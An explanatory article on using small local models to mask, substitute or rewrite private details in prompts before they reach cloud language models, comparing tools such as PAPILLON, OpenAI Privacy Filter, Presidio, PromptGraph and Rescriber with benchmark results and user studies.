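# Local small models that sanitise prompts before they reach cloud language models

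## Why and how a local model edits a prompt before it leaves the device

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on its provider's computers. The user's prompt and any attached documents are sent to those computers, where the company can read them, keep them and train later models on them. Encryption in transit protects the text from eavesdroppers but not from the company, because the text must be decrypted before the model can process it.

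Smaller language models can now run on laptops and phones without sending any data off the device, but they give weaker answers. Prompt sanitising tries to combine some of the privacy of a small model with some of the answer quality of a stronger one. A small model (the local model) on the user's device, or on another machine the user trusts, edits the prompt. A stronger model (the remote model) in a provider's data centre then works from the edited text (the sanitised prompt). Whether this works depends on what people type, how the local model edits it, and whether the user needed the remote model at all.

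### What people disclose

People often reveal personal information to chatbots. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants revealed personal data in 35% of their conversations, and in 51% of those about health. The rate by turn was 22%. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), which used a different set of logs, a Llama model labelled 34.5% of messages (428,865 of them) as containing personal information. The 35% and 34.5% figures are close partly by chance, since the first counts conversations and the second counts messages.

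Users state little of this personal information outright. In the Llama-labelled logs, they stated their age in 1.5% of messages and their gender in 0.3%. They revealed the rest indirectly, while asking for help with money, study, relationships or health. Such disclosures are hard to catch with a tool that searches for typed identifiers, although *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) does list email addresses, passport numbers and location data among the contents of public chat collections.

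People often have a reason for disclosing sensitive details. The students in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tended to share such details when they thought the chatbot needed them, and they considered how much effort it would take to hide them. Some treated information differently depending on whose it was. One had not realised that an address or a date of birth might matter.

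Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the sensitive detail in prompts is unnecessary for the task. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) cites earlier work that found needless sensitive details in 2,849 of 11,305 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, about a quarter. The paper's own filter picked out only 656 of roughly 50,000 queries from WildChat, another public collection, but it was used to choose test cases, not to estimate a rate, so that figure is closer to a lower bound.

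### Three steps and four parties

In *PAPILLON*, Siyan, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) introduced the name Privacy-Conscious Delegation for this three-step arrangement, in which a trusted but weaker model uses an untrusted but stronger one as a tool.

1. The local model reads the user's full request.
2. It produces a changed prompt, and only that prompt goes to the remote model.
3. The device combines the returned answer with the original request to make the final response.

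The last step can be simple, as when the software swaps a real name back in for a placeholder (restoration). It can also be most of the work, if the local model has to write the reply itself using the remote answer as source material. A weak local model can spoil the result at any step by missing a private detail, garbling the prompt, or making poor use of a good answer.

A prompt can affect not only the user who types it and the provider that runs the remote model, but also people it describes who never chose to send anything. Quoted emails and messages made up 30% of the test prompts that Siyan and colleagues used, although they picked that category because it openly contains names. These third parties may also get worse protection than users do. With Mistral-Small as the local model, the PAPILLON pipeline protected private details less well when the prompt did not present them in the first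 person, for example in a request to translate somebody else's text.

The fourth party is the owner of the device on which the local model runs, who need not be the user. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) counts an employer's or a bank's servers as part of the trusted environment when that organisation stands between the user and the remote model. This trust is odd when an employee is writing about a colleague's health, because the employer may be the party who least should read the message. Even on a personal laptop, logs, telemetry and poor disk security can expose what a local model processed, as *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) notes.

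Designers also have to decide what misbehaviour to expect from the provider. A common assumption is that the provider is honest but curious, meaning that it runs the service correctly but tries to learn what it can from what it receives. Such a provider returns the model's real answer, but it may keep every prompt, link prompts from the same account, and use another model to guess the missing parts. A malicious provider might also send back a doctored answer that tricks the local model into revealing more. Ganesh and colleagues point out that the two kinds of provider call for different defences. The honest-but-curious assumption covers the more ordinary risks that Siyan and colleagues had in mind, namely training on users' prompts and breaches of the provider's servers.

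### One prompt, four treatments

Suppose an employee types this:

> Help me write to Joan Pickering, who runs payroll in our Leeds office. She told me she has multiple sclerosis and is going down to three days a week from March. I'm taking over the month-end run, and I don't want her to think we are pushing her out.

A local model could send any of the following in its place.

| Treatment | What leaves the device |
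|---|---|
| Masking | Help me write to [PERSON_1], who runs payroll in our [PLACE_1] office. She told me she has multiple sclerosis and is going down to three days a week from March. I'm taking over the month-end run, and I don't want her to think we are pushing her out. |
| Substitution of false values | Help me write to Carol Whitman, who runs payroll in our Norwich office. She told me she has rheumatoid arthritis and is going down to three days a week from May. I'm taking over the month-end run, and I don't want her to think we are pushing her out. |
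| Rewriting | Draft a warm note to a colleague who is cutting their hours for health reasons. The sender is taking over one of their tasks and wants them to feel secure in the team. |
| Asking about a similar problem | A volunteer treasurer is stepping back after a bereavement, and another volunteer will do the accounts. Show a good message from one to the other. |

Masking here hides only Joan's name and city. The diagnosis stays because a tool that looks for names and addresses has no category for it. A broader tool could replace the diagnosis with [CONDITION_1], but that could mean anything from a bad back to terminal cancer, so the remote model would probably write something bland. Masking does make restoration easy, because the device can look up [PERSON_1] and replace it with Joan's name.

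Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade the output of several sanitisers for leaks. Presidio, Microsoft's rule-based masker, left private details word for word in 51.8% of cases because it did not mask details such as diagnoses and device names. The grader found a leak of some kind in 86.2% of cases. In *As We May Search*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) sanitised 285 legal and medical search queries. They could still recover 61% of the named entities, and search quality fell by 24%.

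Substitution replaces private details with false ones, so the prompt reads naturally and the provider cannot tell from that prompt alone which details are false. In a request for a letter about a sick colleague, the provider still learns that somebody in payroll at the sender's firm has a long-term illness and is cutting her hours. False details also affect the answer. If the local model changes her disease to arthritis, the letter may mention painful hands, and restoring the disease name would leave a letter that describes the wrong condition. Keeping the true disease in the prompt would reveal it to the provider. Substitution therefore works much better for names, which rarely affect the answer, than for facts the answer depends on.

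The rewritten prompt drops the name, the disease, the city, the department and the month. It still reveals that a colleague of the account holder has health trouble and is going part-time, which may be enough to identify the person in a small office. In the same grading exercise, PAPILLON's rewrites kept details verbatim in only 15.8% of cases, but in 50.8% the grading model flagged that the remaining cues, taken together, could identify someone. Nobody tried to find a real person, so the second figure is one model's assessment of the risk. It suggests that a rewrite can pass a search for the original details and still reveal a good deal.

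The local model sends the least private information when it asks the cloud model about a similar problem instead of the user's own. The prompt mentions neither the illness nor the workplace, so the provider learns only what sort of letter the user has in mind. This method demands more of the local model, which has to invent a parallel close enough to be useful but not so close that it reveals what it was meant to hide. It then has to write the real letter from the cloud model's example. A local model that can do all this could perhaps have written the letter to Joan without help.

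None of the four treatments hides the sender. The prompt arrives from an account, often with a name and a payment card attached, and a provider that keeps its records can link Monday's letter to Thursday's question about multiple sclerosis and part-time contracts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their own method is weak against this kind of linkage across sessions. The four treatments also lack a mathematical limit on what they reveal, which differential privacy offers. Ganesh and colleagues reviewed 11 public prompt-privacy tools and found that none used differential privacy. Close to half ran a model locally, and the rest relied on sanitising or on secure hardware.

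Under the theory of contextual integrity, the first question is whether information flows appropriately for its context. For this letter, that means asking whether the remote model needs any information about the illness.

### Two baselines

Judging whether a pipeline is worth using requires comparing its answer quality with two baselines, as well as measuring how much it leaks. The local-only baseline is the quality when the local model answers alone and nothing leaves the device. The unprotected baseline is the quality when the remote model gets the original prompt. A useful pipeline falls between the two, and its improvement over the local-only baseline is what the user gets in exchange for whatever leaked. A pipeline that does no better than the local model alone leaks information without improving the answer.

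Siyan and colleagues reported both, using 2024 models and 237 real prompts. Their score is the share of answers that an automatic judge rated at least as good as the original ChatGPT or GPT-4 reply.

| Set-up | Quality | Private details sent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B alone (local-only) | 81.5% | none |
| GPT-4o-mini, original prompt (unprotected) | 88.2% | all |
| PAPILLON pipeline, before tuning its instructions | 71.8% | 17.4% |
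| PAPILLON pipeline, after tuning | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, redacted prompt | 77.2% | none |

The tuned pipeline recovered 4.0 of the 6.7 points between the baselines. That is nine or ten better answers on 237 prompts, according to a judge that agreed with human raters only about two-thirds of the time. The gain is small but probably real. The untuned pipeline was clearly worse than the local model alone, scoring almost ten points lower and also leaking private details. Redaction had a perfect leakage score but still produced worse answers than the local model alone, although the comparison is a little unfair because no local model put the redacted details back into the answer.

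A pipeline can also do better than the local model alone on one kind of prompt and worse on another. Huang and colleagues reran PAPILLON in 2026 with Llama-3.1-8B on the device and GPT-4o in the cloud. It averaged 70.7, against 74.0 for Llama alone, which sends nothing to the cloud. PAPILLON scored higher on general requests (92.2 to 87.2) but lower on medical exam questions (49.2 to 60.7). On the medical questions, its edited prompts kept only 61.7% of the facts needed for the answer, and 46.7% of those prompts still leaked something the task did not need.

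Sending rewritten prompts to a cloud model helps less when the local model is stronger. The rewriter that Huang and colleagues trained added 12.5 points over the local-only baseline when the local model had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, and a rough guide to its size). The gain was 10.1 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.6 with Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest of the three.

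### How far device-sized models trail the cloud

The case for editing prompts locally depends on how far a model on an ordinary device trails those in the cloud. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the best open-weight models (those anyone may download) have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. This commonly cited figure does not measure the gap for ordinary devices, because most of those open-weight models are far too large for a phone or a laptop.

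Using data to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a single top-end gaming graphics card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It said the real lag may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to the benchmarks. Laptops with plenty of memory can come close to this performance. In April 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rated the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, with its slower reasoning mode off, level with frontier reasoning models from less than a year before.

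Models that run on phones are further behind cloud models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* includes a version for mobile devices, E4B, which scores 58.6% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The 31-billion-parameter version scores 84.3%. In Epoch AI's table, cloud models had reached 54% by June 2024 and 60% by September 2024, so E4B was more than a year and a half behind when it came out in April 2026. Other small models may lag less. In the same table, Tencent's 4-billion-parameter Hunyuan scored 61.1% in August 2025, less than a year behind the cloud. A lag of one to two years seems a fair estimate on this test, though tuning for the benchmark may have inflated the scores.

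Small models also run slowly on phones. Artificial Analysis reported in August 2026 that 33 of 41 compressed small models ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. Two of them tied for the highest average score, 63, over the five tests described in Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems*. The faster of the two took 8 seconds to process a page or two of text and write a couple of paragraphs. A pipeline that uses the local model both to edit the prompt and to merge the answer adds this delay twice.

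The type of task matters more than how far local models lag behind cloud models on average. In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), the best local model answered 88.9% of real chat queries correctly but only 64.9% of reasoning queries. *HARISSA* (2026) likewise attributes small models' failures to questions that need specialist knowledge or several steps. In the test by Zerhoudi and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 56% of questions correctly, against 60% for GPT-4o-mini, when both read the same retrieved Wikipedia passages. The difference is six questions out of 147, and GPT-4o-mini is a weak stand-in for the cloud models of 2026.

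Joan's letter is an easy case. A laptop model could likely write it alone, and sending even a careful rewrite to the cloud would add little. A remote model helps most with problems such as a drug interaction or a disputed contract clause, where the answer often depends on the private facts.

Local models may catch up with cloud models on some hard tasks. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model given eight parallel attempts matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter model given one. Multiple attempts presumably help most when there is a way to identify the correct one, such as running a test suite on code.

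Editing a prompt is easier for a model than answering it, because finding the private spans is a narrow extraction task. On a similar task, extracting stated relationships from text, the tuned small models in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* rivalled frontier models that had no task-specific training. A model with 360 million parameters needed about 120 milliseconds per extraction on an ordinary processor. Untuned models are less dependable. *Less Is More* (2026), on building small models into a mobile app, describes output that breaks off midway or has the right format but the wrong values. A masking model with these faults would miss names or restore them in the wrong places. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026), one developer's test, reports better extraction. With its reasoning mode off, Gemma's E4B extracted all 40 requested fields from sentences, but it got only two of six search patterns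 right. A small model trained only to find private spans is therefore a safer choice than a general one prompted to do so.

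## OpenAI Privacy Filter: masking identifiers and restoring them

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model of this specialised kind. It only marks personal identifiers in text, and other software then replaces them with placeholders. Anyone may download the model, and it runs on a laptop or in a web browser.

### How Privacy Filter labels a prompt

OpenAI (2026) started with a smaller relative of its open-weight gpt-oss language models, trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It replaced the layer that predicts tokens with one that labels them. A next-token predictor uses only the text before each token, so OpenAI also changed the model to use 128 tokens on either side. The text after a token often helps identify it, as when the words "is my home landline number" follow a string of digits. OpenAI then trained the converted model on public and synthetic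 text with the identifiers marked.

Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses about 50 million at a time, because it sends each token through only 4 of the 128 small sub-networks in each layer. It labels every token in a single pass, which is faster than having a chatbot rewrite the prompt token by token to mask it. It also cannot garble the wording, because it generates no text.

Privacy Filter has eight labels: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web or IP addresses, identifying dates such as a birthday, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. None of them covers health, so the filter would mark Joan Pickering's name but not her diagnosis in the request for a letter to her.

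The software also has to join labelled tokens into spans. Each of the eight labels comes in four versions, for a token that begins a span, continues it, ends it or forms a span alone. With one more label for ordinary text, that makes 33. Suppose the model gives "Joan" a 60% chance of beginning a name and a 30% chance of being a complete one, and gives "Pickering" a 50% chance of being ordinary text and a 45% chance of ending a name. Choosing the most likely label for each word would produce an invalid sequence, in which a name has a beginning but no end. Viterbi decoding instead compares whole sequences and allows only valid ones. Here "begin, end" scores 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27, against 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 for masking "Joan" alone, so the software masks the full name.

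The decoder also adds a score for each step from one label to the next, and users can adjust these scores. Making it easier to start and continue a span raises recall but also hides more harmless text.

### Rules and entity recognition in Presidio

Microsoft's Presidio instead runs a set of recognisers, each of which detects one kind of identifier. Some match character patterns, which suits card numbers and email addresses because they have a regular form. Names do not, so Presidio finds them with spaCy, an open-source language library whose statistical model tags people and places. By default, Presidio replaces each identifier it finds with its type in square brackets (*SurrogateShield*, 2026).

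Pattern matching alone is not enough to remove personal data. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) tested a sample program that turns résumés into profiles. Patterns caught 88.9% of the personal data but missed every name not known in advance. Presidio caught everything, as did a faster mix of patterns and spaCy. The mix took about 13 milliseconds, while the language model call it protected took nine seconds. The test covered only one tidy workflow, and Presidio does far worse on broader tests.

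Presidio's name recogniser tags anyone's name, while OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to mark only private people. If a prompt asked for a comparison of two famous novelists, Presidio would probably hide both names, and the cloud model could not make the comparison. But Presidio is easier to adapt because users can configure its recognisers. Changing what Privacy Filter hides requires further training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text*.

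### Placeholders and the restoration table

Privacy Filter's standard output is hard to reverse because different names get the same placeholder. In the example OpenAI published with the release, Maya Chen writes to Jordan, and both names become [PRIVATE_PERSON]. A remote model could not tell the two apart, and the device could not match each placeholder to the right name. But the tool can also list the text and position of every span it detects, so other software can number the placeholders and keep a table of what each one stands for.

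*PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with such a table. The device replaces each protected span with an opaque placeholder such as [P1] and keeps the table private. When the answer comes back, the device checks each placeholder against the table before restoring the original. If the remote model has altered a placeholder or invented a new one, the device leaves it unresolved. Gu and colleagues do not report how often that happens, although a user would notice it at once. Opaque placeholders also hide from the remote model whether [P1] is a person or a city. A typed placeholder such as [PERSON_1] would give the model that information, but would also reveal it to the provider.

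PromptGraph can hide more than identifiers. It masks each span in turn and measures how much harder it becomes for a local classifier to infer a sensitive attribute, such as a health condition. A span's privacy score P is either this drop or the score from pattern-matching rules, whichever is larger. The software also estimates how much each pair of spans depends on each other for meaning, which gives a dependency score I. It then looks for the set of spans to hide, S, that maximises

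F(S) = (sum of P over the hidden spans) − λ × (sum of I over pairs with at least one hidden span)

The number λ sets how much weight the system gives to keeping context. PromptGraph could hide "multiple sclerosis" this way even though no rule matches it.

Gu and colleagues tested two attacks by an honest-but-curious provider that sees only the sanitised prompt and the raw answer. The provider succeeds at a recovery attack if it reconstructs the exact hidden value, and at an attribute-inference attack if it works out the value's type or meaning. The researchers compared PromptGraph with simple pattern masking and with HaS, an earlier system that replaces entities and restores them afterwards.

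| Method | Exact value recovered | Attribute inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern masking | about 9% | 70% |
| HaS | 28–30% | 71–72% |
| PromptGraph | 4.5–5% | about 35% |
| PromptGraph without the classifier score | 23% | 56% |

The last row, which Gu and colleagues measured with only one of their three remote models, suggests that much of the protection comes from hiding contextual clues. The attacker could still infer the attribute about a third of the time. The attacker in these tests also had no other records about the user, whereas a real provider may have months of them.

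The effect on answer quality is much less clear. The "remote" models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and no baseline was run on unprotected prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, PromptGraph scored 24.8% on MedQA, about the same as guessing on these medical exam questions, which have four or five options each. Pattern masking scored only 17.1%, although it should leave most of an exam question intact, so a fault in the test set-up may have lowered all the scores.

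The results for λ are also puzzling. Removing the dependency scores cut the MedQA result from 24.8% to 11.7%. Setting λ to zero also removes them from the formula, yet Gu and colleagues report that quality hardly changed between λ = 0 and 0.2, the value they used. The attack results are therefore more informative than the claim that PromptGraph balances privacy against usefulness.

### OpenAI's own scores

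On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six languages, OpenAI reported recall of 98.04% and precision of 94.04%. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two, was 96% and rose to 97.43% after corrections to the benchmark's labels.

These figures count tokens, so a model that hides nine of the ten tokens in an address gets 90% credit even if the house number is still showing. Counted by whole spans, F1 was 92.6%, or 94.2% after the corrections. The model card does not give an overall recall for spans, but its results by language are almost certainly span scores, because their F1 also averages 92.6%. Their recall averages 96%. Span scoring can be too harsh, since a mask that covers one word too many also counts as an error.

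The corrections raised precision more than recall, which only rose from 98.0% to 98.1%. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to review spans that Privacy Filter had marked but the benchmark had not, and GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 of them as real identifiers. People checked 100 of those classifications and agreed with all of them. OpenAI also used GPT-5.4 to review spans that Privacy Filter had missed, but people agreed with its classifications only 85% of the time, so OpenAI didn't change those labels. This was cautious, since some of the apparent misses were probably errors in the benchmark too.

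OpenAI also published tests in which the filter did worse. On short synthetic English examples, recall was 86.3% when a clue such as "This is my home landline number" came just before the identifier, and 58.4% when there was no clue. Without a clue, recall for phone numbers was only 31.8%. For addresses, it was 41.4% even with a clue. These results matter because people do paste bare numbers and addresses into chatbots, although a real prompt usually has more context than a lone string of digits. When digits were spelled out as words, recall was 67.4%.

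OpenAI says Privacy Filter does not guarantee anonymity or legal compliance. It warns that the model may miss initials, uncommon names and names that follow regional customs, and may mask the names of public figures or places by mistake. It recommends keeping human review for medical, legal, financial and personnel work.

Further training can help, but the result depends on what the new examples label as private. On SPY, a synthetic set of medical and legal questions, training on a tenth of the available examples raised F1 from 54.5% to 96.2%. SPY labels only details about the person asking, so part of the improvement came from learning to ignore other people in the text. A filter tuned this way might let Joan's name through.

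### Independent tests

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tests the model without further training on 32 benchmarks, counting a detection only if its span boundaries are exact. Recall was 84.9% on AI4Privacy (a synthetic set from the makers of PII-Masking-300k), 70.4% on Nemotron-PII (also synthetic) and 49.0% on English financial text. In the financial documents, the model caught formatted account numbers but missed identifying details in the prose, such as employers' names. Its eight categories don't include employers, so these misses reflect the choice of categories as much as the model's accuracy.

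Uppala also reports F1 scores of 3% to 4% for Ukrainian and Farsi. That test used encyclopaedic text, where many of the people named are presumably public figures whose names Privacy Filter should leave unmasked. Even in English, it scored only 40% on this text. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, recall was 89.0% for Russian and 85.6% for Arabic. The model is probably weaker outside the Latin alphabet, but by less than the near-zero scores suggest.

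Benchmark labels are a further source of error. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) used GPT-5 Mini to relabel AI4Privacy under stricter definitions. In five categories, 59% to 86% of the items labelled in either version were labelled only in the original. One was labelled a passport number, though nothing in the sentence suggested a passport. Two other models judged a sample of such disagreements and chose the new labels about 70% of the time. For a masker, though, hiding an unexplained code is usually harmless.

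*REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic test so far. It has 200 hand-labelled documents, about half of them based on real forms, letters and records. The median document has 108 labelled spans, compared with 3 in AI4Privacy. Some spans are mandatory, meaning nobody should share them in any setting. Others are contextual, and a model may hide or leave them.

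Their measure, R-Score, is the number of mandatory entities hidden, divided by the total number of mandatory entities plus penalties. A masker is penalised for hiding harmless text or for hiding only part of a contextual span. If a document has four mandatory entities and a masker hides three of them plus part of one harmless phrase, it scores 3 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.6. A masker that hides all four can still score below 1 if it also hides harmless text, so a low R-Score doesn't necessarily mean that private details leaked.

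| | All 200 documents | 48 documents also given to people |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Best frontier model | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| People (majority choice) | not tested | 0.77 |

Privacy Filter and one other model shared the best score among the small specialised models. Its results were uneven, and it scored 0.36 or less on the worst fifth of the 48 documents. The frontier models do better, but using a cloud model for masking would expose the identifiers that masking is meant to keep out of the cloud.

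The human score is not an upper limit either, because the 85 participants were not privacy experts. They hid 89.4% of the mandatory items but only 47.7% of the contextual ones. Some hid nearly every contextual item and others hardly any, so no fixed set of labels would satisfy all of them. The benchmark also leaves out the user's question, which often determines whether a detail is needed.

### General models as maskers

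A larger general-purpose model is not necessarily better at masking than a small specialised one. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling* (Langiu, 2026) tested local models that had to shorten a prompt and remove its secrets at the same time. Leakage here means the share of planted secrets, such as health details or cryptographic keys, still present in the outgoing text.

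| Local model | Prompts tested | Secrets leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1,000 of mixed difficulty | 420 of 3,250 (12.9%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | the hardest quarter of those | 420 of 1,250 (33.6%) |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30B | 50 hard ones | 117 of 215 (54.4%) |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 50 hard ones | 3 of 250 (1.2%) |

The 12.9% figure includes many easy prompts on which the 7B model leaked nothing, so it is not comparable with the three below it. All the 7B model's leaks came from prompts with company secrets buried in long server logs, and the larger models were tested only on prompts of that kind. On these hard prompts, leakage rose from 33.6% to 54.4% and then fell to 1.2% as model size increased.

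The models in those rows differ in more than size. They come from different families, one is built for programming, and Langiu compressed their weights to different degrees. The two sets of 50 prompts also contained different numbers of secrets. In a smaller trial on a single type of server log, a 32B model leaked nothing, while a 104B model leaked a good deal. An earlier run with the same 7B model leaked at least one secret in each of 40 prompts, including the easy kinds that it later handled perfectly. The software running the model changed between the two runs, which may have affected the results as much as a change in size would.

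Better training can also make up for a model's small size. Hsu and Berlin's detector has 141 million parameters, less than a tenth of Privacy Filter's total. At a low false-alarm rate, it had the highest recall in 9 of 14 comparisons with Privacy Filter and two other detectors, even on the benchmarks' original labels. Doubling its size added less than one percentage point of recall. Langiu recommends running fixed rules over the text before a general model sees it.

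### From identifiers to prompts

A recall of 98% is less safe than it sounds, because one missed name can identify the person in a prompt. If a masker catches each identifier independently with probability r, the chance that it misses at least one of n identifiers is 1 − rⁿ. For r = 0.98 and n = 10, this is about 18%. The table gives the same calculation for the 96% span recall implied by OpenAI's results and for the roughly 85% that Uppala found on AI4Privacy.

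| Recall per identifier | 3 identifiers | 10 identifiers | 30 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 6% | 18% | 45% |
| 96% | 12% | 34% | 71% |
| 85% | 39% | 80% | 99% |

To keep leaks below one in a hundred prompts with ten identifiers each, a masker would need a recall of about 99.9%.

The calculation assumes that every identifier is equally hard to find and that recall is the same on real prompts as on the benchmark. It also applies recall measured on tokens to whole identifiers, which probably makes the 18% figure too low. It counts any miss as a leak, whether the exposed text is a full name or one digit of a postcode.

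It also assumes that misses are independent, which is unlikely. A model that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably fail each time the name appears. With 98% recall and ten identifiers per prompt, the share of prompts with a leak could be as low as 2%, if every leaking prompt leaked all ten, or as high as 20%, if none leaked more than one. Clustering would mean fewer leaking prompts, but each would expose far more, and people with uncommon names would face a higher risk than the average suggests.

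## Rescriber: the user decides what to hide

Privacy Filter applies the same eight labels to every prompt, but whether a detail should stay often depends on the task and the person typing. *Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chrome extension that leaves the decision to the user. A local model highlights possible private details in the ChatGPT input box, and the user chooses what to do with each one before pressing send.

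### How the extension works

When the user stops typing, the extension gives a general language model the prompt and a list of 13 categories to flag. These include health, money and education, so the model could flag Joan Pickering's multiple sclerosis as well as her name. Its instructions exclude public information, so a pop star's name should stay in a question about her songs.

The user can leave a highlighted detail alone, replace it or make it vaguer. If the user replaces it, the extension inserts a numbered placeholder such as [NAME1], then puts the original detail back in ChatGPT's answer.

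To make a detail vaguer, Rescriber instructs the local model to rewrite the message, changing only the selected parts. For one participant, the model changed "Yonkers, NY" to "a city in NY", and ChatGPT could still recommend places in the region. For another, it changed "downtown Troy" to "State Park", which the participant rejected. Because users see each change before they send the prompt, they can catch a bad rewrite that an automatic pipeline would let through.

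Zhou and colleagues built one version of Rescriber with Llama 3 8B, compressed to run on an Apple computer with at least 16 GB of memory, and another with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o version sends the unedited prompt to OpenAI, so it serves only as a reference for what a much larger model would find. It also groups different spellings of the same name, which was too slow to do in the local version. In a pilot test without this grouping, the extension hid a full name but missed the same name written with a comma in the middle.

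### Detection and speed

Zhou and colleagues tested detection on 240 texts from AI4Privacy, after two of them had checked the labels.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Presidio | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Llama rarely flagged harmless text, but it missed more than a third of the private details. It outperformed Presidio only on precision, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that both of their versions outperform Presidio. Recall matters more in a tool like this, because a user can ignore a false alarm but may never notice a detail the tool missed.

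Both language models date from spring 2024, and newer small detectors do better. Privacy Filter's recall was about 85% in Uppala's AI4Privacy test, close to GPT-4o's recall here, although the two tests used different texts and categories.

On an Apple M2 computer with 24 GB of memory, Llama took 3.4 seconds on average to find all the personal details. The extension shows each detail as soon as the model lists it, so the first one appeared after 2.0 seconds. An M1 Max with 64 GB finished in 1.1 seconds, faster than GPT-4o over the internet (1.4 seconds). Eight people installed the local version on their own Macs and used it to write an email. Their median rating was 6.5 out of 7 for comfort with the detection time and 5 for ease of use. All eight were 34 or younger and had Macs with recent Apple chips.

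### What users noticed and what they missed

The main study had 12 participants in the United States, all of whom already had privacy concerns about ChatGPT. Each tried both versions, without knowing which was which, on a prompt of their own and on an invented one. The invented tasks were answering an email, analysing a table of data and thanking a therapist. Llama ran on a rented Google server so that its speed was the same for everyone.

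In attempts that produced a satisfactory answer, participants hid an average of 4.1 details with Llama and 8.0 with GPT-4o. Judging by the averages for each task, about 70% of the hidden details came from the data table, which only four people worked on. The two-to-one difference therefore depends heavily on one kind of prompt.

Participants' ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly. On a five-point scale, the medians were equal on two of the four questions, and Llama's were half a point and one point lower on the other two. Twelve people are too few to show that users found the versions equally good, but the ratings clearly did not fall in proportion to the number of details hidden. Participants had no full list of private details to check against, so they compared each version with ordinary ChatGPT, and one called it "a massive step up".

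Zhou and colleagues warn that such a tool can give users a false sense of privacy. *Disclose with Care* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people who edited their transcripts after an interview with a chatbot. Those with AI suggestions left far fewer identifiers in than those without, but the two groups felt about equally comfortable.

Even users who notice that a detector has missed something may not hide it themselves. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, four participants noticed or suspected that a privacy panel had missed sensitive details, such as a bank account number, but none of them hid anything further. Only one participant looked for details that the panel would not catch. User review is therefore a weak safeguard for a detector that misses a third of what it should find.

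Some of Rescriber's users reacted strongly when they noticed that it had missed personal information. One said the tool immediately lost all credibility with him. Others lost confidence when a second run on the same text highlighted different details. Zhou and colleagues suggest showing results from several models side by side, so that users can see that no single model catches everything.

People also learned from the highlights what to look for. One participant kept hiding the phrase "polyvagal therapist" even when a later run didn't flag it. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants reported becoming more cautious about what they sent to chatbots. People who have just taken part in a privacy study may say this without changing their habits for long.

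Hiding details reduced answer quality only slightly. Participants were satisfied in 84% of attempts. GPT-4o then compared the answers from those attempts with answers to the original prompts and rated them about equal, except on the data table, where the many placeholders made the content somewhat worse. Because this comparison excluded the unsatisfactory attempts, it overstates the tool's performance.

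Participants could not always predict which details ChatGPT needed. One removed health information, expecting a poorer answer, but got a very similar one. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2026) has since proposed a way to measure how much detail a given model needs, by finding the least revealing version of a prompt that still gets a useful answer from it.

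### Choosing a balance in Adanonymizer

Reviewing every highlight takes effort, and one of Rescriber's users complained that it interrupted his habit of typing and pressing enter. *Adanonymizer* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2024) instead lets users set an overall balance by dragging a point around a panel with privacy on one axis and answer quality on the other. A local Qwen2.5-7B model then replaces some of the private details with false values, depending on where the point is.

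Zhang and colleagues based the panel on a survey of 221 people in China. Respondents rated 74 types of information on how risky each was to share and how much worse an answer would be without it. The two ratings were not significantly correlated, so a tool could often hide risky details that are not needed for the answer. For example, respondents considered identity details riskier than health details but less important to the answer.

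A curve across the panel marks the best quality available at each level of privacy. Each type of information has a risk score P and a quality score M, which is low if answers depend heavily on that type. At privacy level p, the height of the curve is

quality(p) = the lowest M among all types with P > p

Each score applies to a type of information, so a city has the same score in a request for restaurant tips, where the model needs it, as in a request to proofread an email, where it does not. The scores are also based on people's guesses about what a model needs, and Rescriber's users sometimes guessed wrong.

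In a study of 36 students aged 18 to 26, with GPT-4o as the remote model, users spent an average of 11.5 seconds adjusting the edited text, compared with 31.7 seconds when the software made all the choices and 35.3 seconds when they controlled only the privacy level. With a word-replacement method based on differential privacy, they spent 101.8 seconds. These times exclude processing, which took less than ten seconds.

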